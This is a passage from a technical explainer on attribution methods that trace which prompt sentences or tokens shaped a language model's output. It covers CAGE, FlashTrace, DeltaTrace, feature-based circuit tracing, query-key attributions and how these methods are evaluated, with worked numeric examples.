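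To pass this credit back, we start with the first generated sentence, which gets all its credit from "The key is in the blue bag". The second gets 0.1 from "The key is in the blue bag" directly and 0.5 through the first generated sentence, for a total of 0.6, and the other 0.4 from "The blue bag is in the car". The answer gets 0.6 of its credit from the second generated sentence, so 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 goes to "The key is in the blue bag" and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to "The blue bag is in the car". Adding the 0.1 that came through the first generated sentence gives final scores of 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30, so "The key is in the blue bag" now has the highest score even though it has no direct influence on the answer.

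If $A$ is the table of weights, written as a square matrix with rows of zeros for the prompt, the same calculation for all sentences at once is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the routes with one sentence in between, and so on. The series ends by itself because influence never runs backwards in the text. The calculation resembles attention rollout, with sentences in place of layers.

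The weights can come from any attribution method that scores the influence of earlier text on later text. If $T_{ij}$ is the raw score of sentence $j$ for generated sentence $i$, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

The graph shows which prompt sentences were used together, but this information is lost when we reduce the graph to one score per prompt sentence. In the example, the sentences about the key and the bag both feed into the second generated sentence, and the sentence about the garage enters only at the third. Similarly, a model that has to find matching entries might write "A matches B" and then "C matches D". The graph would have one node fed by A and B and another fed by C and D, while four equal scores would not show which entries were paired.

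### How well CAGE works

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with the usual practice of adding up the direct scores and ignoring links between generated sentences.

One test of CAGE inserted irrelevant sentences into short mathematical word problems. A relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the total score was between half and one and a half times an equal share. With leave-one-out ablation as the scoring method, CAGE raised average coverage from 19–26% to 42–44%. Across all five scoring methods, coverage rose in 17 of 20 comparisons and fell slightly in the other three.

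This measure overrates methods that spread credit evenly. Suppose a problem has four relevant and four irrelevant sentences, and a method gives all eight the same score. Each relevant sentence then has a share of 1/8, which is exactly half of an equal share among the four relevant sentences (1/4), so the method gets perfect coverage without distinguishing relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. Passing credit back tends to spread it, and some of CAGE's gain may come from that alone.

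The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE identified more influential sentences in all 120 comparisons, which covered word problems, multi-step questions and a task of copying facts from a list. The average improvement was 11% to 16%, depending on the set of comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.169 against 0.168 for the area under the curve, but the largest were over 30%.

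An example from the copying task shows how easy it is to read too much into a traced score. A model copied the second, third and fifth facts from a list of five. When Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to explain the last two copies, it also gave credit to the second fact. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already written to avoid repeating it. But the second fact would get credit if its copy influenced the later ones in any way, including their style or format, and the graph doesn't distinguish between these kinds of influence.

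Removing negative scores causes a related loss. If the text also says "The key is not in the red box", that sentence may lower the probability of an intermediate step that the model wrote anyway, and CAGE would give it a score of zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative weights would make the scores along long chains grow, cancel out or change sign repeatedly. In a test on 100 questions with Qwen3-8B, keeping the raw scores did make the deletion results worse. They were much worse for leave-one-out ablation (from 0.186 to 0.214) but barely worse for a method that combines attention with gradients (from 0.351 to 0.354).

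Making every row add up to 1 can inflate very small scores. Suppose the model writes a sentence based on what it learned in training, and the two most influential prompt sentences have raw scores of only 0.002 and 0.001. CAGE turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, so the prompt gets full credit for information that came from training. Redundant evidence can cause the same problem. The two mentions of Tuesday both have leave-one-out scores near zero, and dividing by the row's sum magnifies the remaining noise.

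In a multi-turn conversation, the user's later messages are also sources, even though they come after some of the model's sentences. Their rows in the table are all zeros because the model did not write them. Credit therefore stops at these messages, even if the user was only repeating something the model had said earlier. For example, "Then I'll look in the car" would count as independent evidence about the key.

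### Scoring thousands of generated tokens at once

CAGE works with sentences because a table covering every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation. FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, keeps single tokens as sources but treats the text to be explained as one block.

It measures how much of a vector comes from a given contribution. For a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$, the score is

$$\text{prox}(z, y) = \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\bigr)$$

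where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. The score is the amount by which the vector would shrink without the contribution, or zero if it would grow. Earlier methods computed it separately for each generated token. FlashTrace instead adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the block $S$, adds up what source token $j$ contributed to them, and compares the two sums. For one attention head, the second sum is

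$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}\tilde v_j = \tilde v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the token's value vector mapped back to full length, as before. Since this vector is the same for every position that reads it, the method can add up the attention weights first and multiply only once.

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain 5,000 generated tokens, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. The measurements used five large GPUs and an input of only 100 tokens. FlashTrace also needs the attention weights of every layer, so it must either recompute them or store them, which takes memory that grows with the square of the text's length.

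To get from the answer to the source, FlashTrace works in rounds, which Pan and colleagues call hops. It first scores the answer. It then takes the reasoning tokens as the block to be explained, each weighted by its score from the first round, and scores that block. With $w^{(k)}$ for the scores from round $k$ and $\rho_k$ for the share that falls on the reasoning, the final scores of the input tokens are

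$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

In all their experiments, Pan and colleagues stopped after $w^{(1)}$. If we treat the shares in the table as FlashTrace's scores, the first round gives 0.30 to the sentence about the garage and 0.70 to the reasoning. The second round divides that 0.70, giving 0.16 to the sentence about the key and the bag, 0.24 to the one about the bag and the car, and 0.30 to the model's own first sentence, where it stays. The key, car and garage sentences therefore score 0.16, 0.24 and 0.30, compared with 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30 in the complete calculation. The key sentence drops from first place to last because its missing 0.30 has to pass through two generated sentences.

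Adding vectors can also hide a contribution. Suppose two generated tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a source token supplied all of the first vector and none of the second. If we score the generated tokens separately, the source token's contribution to the first is 1. But the two vectors add up to zero, so the source token's score for the block is 0.

Pan and colleagues tested how much this kind of approximation worsens attributions by comparing FlashTrace with a version that scores every reasoning token separately. On multi-step questions from MorehopQA, FlashTrace's areas under the curve in two deletion tests, where smaller is better, were 10% and 6% larger, but it took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2. The speedup seems worth the loss in quality, at least for questions of this kind.

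### Finding every link of the chain

In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the model must follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text, so the researchers know which tokens are relevant. The table gives the percentage of these tokens that each method ranked in its top 10%. A random ranking would score 10%. FlashTrace builds on IFR, an earlier method.

| Method | Chain of 4 steps | Chain of 6 steps | Chain of 10 steps | HotpotQA |
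|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 32.9 |
| AttnLRP | 22.9 | 20.2 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| IFR | 25.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 | 26.8 |
| FlashTrace | 75.5 | 65.9 | 51.4 | 38.4 |

On the chains, FlashTrace finds about three times as many of the relevant tokens as the next best method. Leave-one-out does worse than chance there, perhaps because the model's reasoning repeats the assignments, which makes each one in the input redundant. FlashTrace's lead on HotpotQA is much smaller. When a text contains eight hidden messages to retrieve, FlashTrace finds only 7.5% of the relevant tokens, and no method does noticeably better.

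Deletion tests on the same chains barely distinguish FlashTrace from IFR. For four steps, the area under the curve is 0.110 for FlashTrace and 0.102 for IFR, so IFR is slightly ahead although it found a third as many of the right tokens. A likely reason is that the answer depends on every link in the chain, so once one link is removed, it makes no difference whether the method also identified the others. Deletion tests of this kind can therefore show that a method found something essential, but they are a poor test of whether it found everything.

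They also measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, so a source sentence that shaped a digression in the reasoning would count as important even if it didn't affect the answer.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, explain a fixed response without going through it in rounds. Their method is based on how the response's log-probability would change if the input tokens were masked. Each token's score is the product of two vectors, one for how masking changes the token's own vector and one for how strongly such a change affects the response's log-probability. The scores can be negative, so they can show that a sentence made the response less likely. In the researchers' own tests on one model, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the hidden messages than FlashTrace. *Tracing the Evidence*, which deals with models that read images as well as text,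 adds up several paths between positions in a single computation.

### Learned features inside the network

A model that answers immediately writes no intermediate sentences, but its layers may still go through the same steps. Researchers can trace those steps with a different kind of attribution graph, whose nodes are inside the network.

The vector at one position mixes many kinds of information, so a graph of whole vectors would be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train an additional network to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction that the vector can point in, and ideally each one stands for something recognisable, such as "blue bag" or "a place where something is kept". If $f_a(j)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $j$ and $d_a$ is its direction, the vector there is approximately

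$$x_j \approx \sum_a f_a(j)\, d_a$$

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described graphs built from such features in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each node is a feature at one position in one layer, and each link is the effect of one feature on another in a later layer. For a link that runs through an attention head from position $j$ to position $i$, the weight is

$$a_{ij}\, f_a(j)\; \bigl(W_O W_V d_a\bigr)\cdot e_b$$

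Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the matrix $W_V$ computes the head's value vectors, the matrix $W_O$ maps the head's result back to full length, and $e_b$ is the direction feature $b$ responds to.

The formula treats the attention weight as a fixed number. This makes all the links simple products that add up, but it leaves out why the head attended to position $j$. In the three-layer example from an earlier section, the last position used "blue bag" as a query to find "car". With the attention weights fixed, the graph has a strong link from "car" to the answer but none from "blue bag" at the last position, because that feature affected only which position the head attended to.

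The graph therefore leaves out the first sentence, just as a heat map of the last layer does.

### Why a head looked where it did

Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) fills this gap with query-key attributions. The head's query and key are both computed from vectors that the features describe, so the attention score before softmax can be written as a sum over pairs of features:

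$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; (W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that compute queries and keys. Each term belongs to one feature at the position that is looking and one at the position it looks at.

Suppose the text also contains the sentence "The red box is on the shelf", and the last position has two features, "looking for a place" and "blue bag". The table gives invented contributions to the attention scores, already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

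| Pair of features | Score for "car" | Score for "shelf" |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a place, and is a place | 1 | 1 |
| Blue bag, and goes with the blue bag | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 |

If the head can attend only to these two positions, softmax gives "car" a weight of 0.95. Without the second pair, the two positions would have equal total scores and equal weights. The head therefore attends more to "car" because of the match between the two mentions of the bag. The first pair adds the same amount to the scores for "car" and "shelf", and raising all scores equally doesn't change the softmax weights. A query-key attribution for one position can mislead a reader who doesn't compare it with the scores for other positions.

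These attributions describe joint evidence directly, because each term is a product of two features and is zero if either is absent. They show which pair of features matched, which an attention weight cannot do. But they explain only one head at one pair of positions, and 30 active features on each side already give 900 terms. To trace "blue bag" at the last position back to the word in the first sentence, a reader also has to work through earlier heads, which have their own query-key attributions. Since the features only approximate the vectors, part of the score is not attributed to any feature.

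### Failures that show in the scores, in the graph or in neither

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* examines how often a graph explains something that a heat map doesn't, using mistakes that models made on four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MATH covers mathematics, EvalPlus covers programming, and GAIA2 consists of long tasks with tools. The models were small, Qwen3-0.6B for the first three benchmarks and Qwen3-4B for GAIA2, where the input averaged about 12,000 tokens.

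For each failure, the researchers looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the error. They used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens. A positive attribution score on an input token means the token favoured the wrong choice.

They also built graphs of how this credit moved from layer to layer, using the whole vector at each position as a node instead of learned features. The paper gives practical reasons for this choice: feature-based graphs take a lot of computation, usually work only for short prompts, require a new set of features for each model, and need an expert to read them.

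On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat map alone revealed most of the failures. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even with the graph. In a more detailed analysis of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heat map revealed the problem in 34 (60%).

Another set of counts suggests that the graph explained few of those 23. The researchers sorted failures by type only if the heat map or the graph had explained them. In their first round of labelling, they sorted 18 of 21 failures from IFEval, 12 of 19 from EvalPlus and 5 of 16 from MATH. The total, 35 of 56, is about the same share as the heat map explained alone. If the two counts are comparable, only a few percent of the failures were explained by the graph but not the heat map, and somewhat under 40% were explained by neither. This estimate is rough because labels may have changed between rounds.

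The labels are uncertain because they depend on people's judgment of whether a picture explained a failure. At first, two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

One case shows what a graph can add to a heat map. The prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then suggest names for a tonic, in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. In the heat map, "First" supported the mistake and the words about brackets opposed it, but this doesn't explain why the model made the mistake. The graph shows that the credit for the brackets jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16, briefly exceeding the credit for "First". Then "First" made several large contributions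 in layers 18 to 23 and ended with more credit.

This describes the contest in more detail, but it still doesn't explain why the later layers favoured "First". In a MATH case that is even harder to explain, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4" and then continued with "0" instead of "1". The right digit depends on a calculation, and a graph that treats each position's vector as one node can't show how the model carried it out.

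The selection of cases favours these methods. The researchers kept a failure only if replacing a single token restored a correct answer, and 17% to 41% of failures on each benchmark qualified. The most common reason for exclusion was that they found no such token. The sample therefore underrepresents errors that build up over several steps, for which tracing would be most useful. They also switched off the models' separate reasoning mode on every benchmark except GAIA2.

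Another experiment supports the heat maps. In 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP scores and 3.7 with gradient scores. However, a model that no longer prefers the wrong token may still not give the right one.

### Small links that add up

A complete graph would link almost every pair of positions in neighbouring layers, so researchers prune it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* drops nodes with very little credit. For each pair of layers, it keeps the strongest links until they account for 85% of the total, then removes everything that no longer connects to the answer.

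Pruning works when a few strong links carry the evidence. But if one link has a weight of 0.86 and fourteen others have 0.01 each, pruning removes the fourteen, although together they carry 14% of the credit. In a question about 100 reviews, the graph might keep a strong link from the words "how many" and lose the individual reviews. Losses can also accumulate. If each of three steps keeps 85% of the credit on a route, only 61% of it remains at the end.

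Computing the links takes time even before pruning, because a simple procedure needs a separate backward pass through the network for every node. Processing several nodes together is faster. For an input of 63 tokens, handling 16 nodes at once reduced the time from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds. For 1,508 tokens, the best setting reduced it only from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds.

### Two links that need each other

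Even an unpruned graph doesn't show whether a node needs both of two inputs or only one, just as equal attention weights are compatible with both AND and OR. If a feature receives an input of 1 from each of two sentences, it needs both to activate when its threshold is 1.5 and only one when its threshold is 0.5, but the links look the same.

The same is true of written reasoning. CAGE multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, so no term depends on two routes together. If it assigns half the credit for a generated sentence to each of two earlier sentences, removing one of them might invalidate the conclusion or leave it unchanged.

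The graph provides a short list of sentence pairs to check, so one doesn't have to test every pair in a long document. For two sentences that meet at a node, one can remove each separately, then both, and have the model write its reasoning again from that point.
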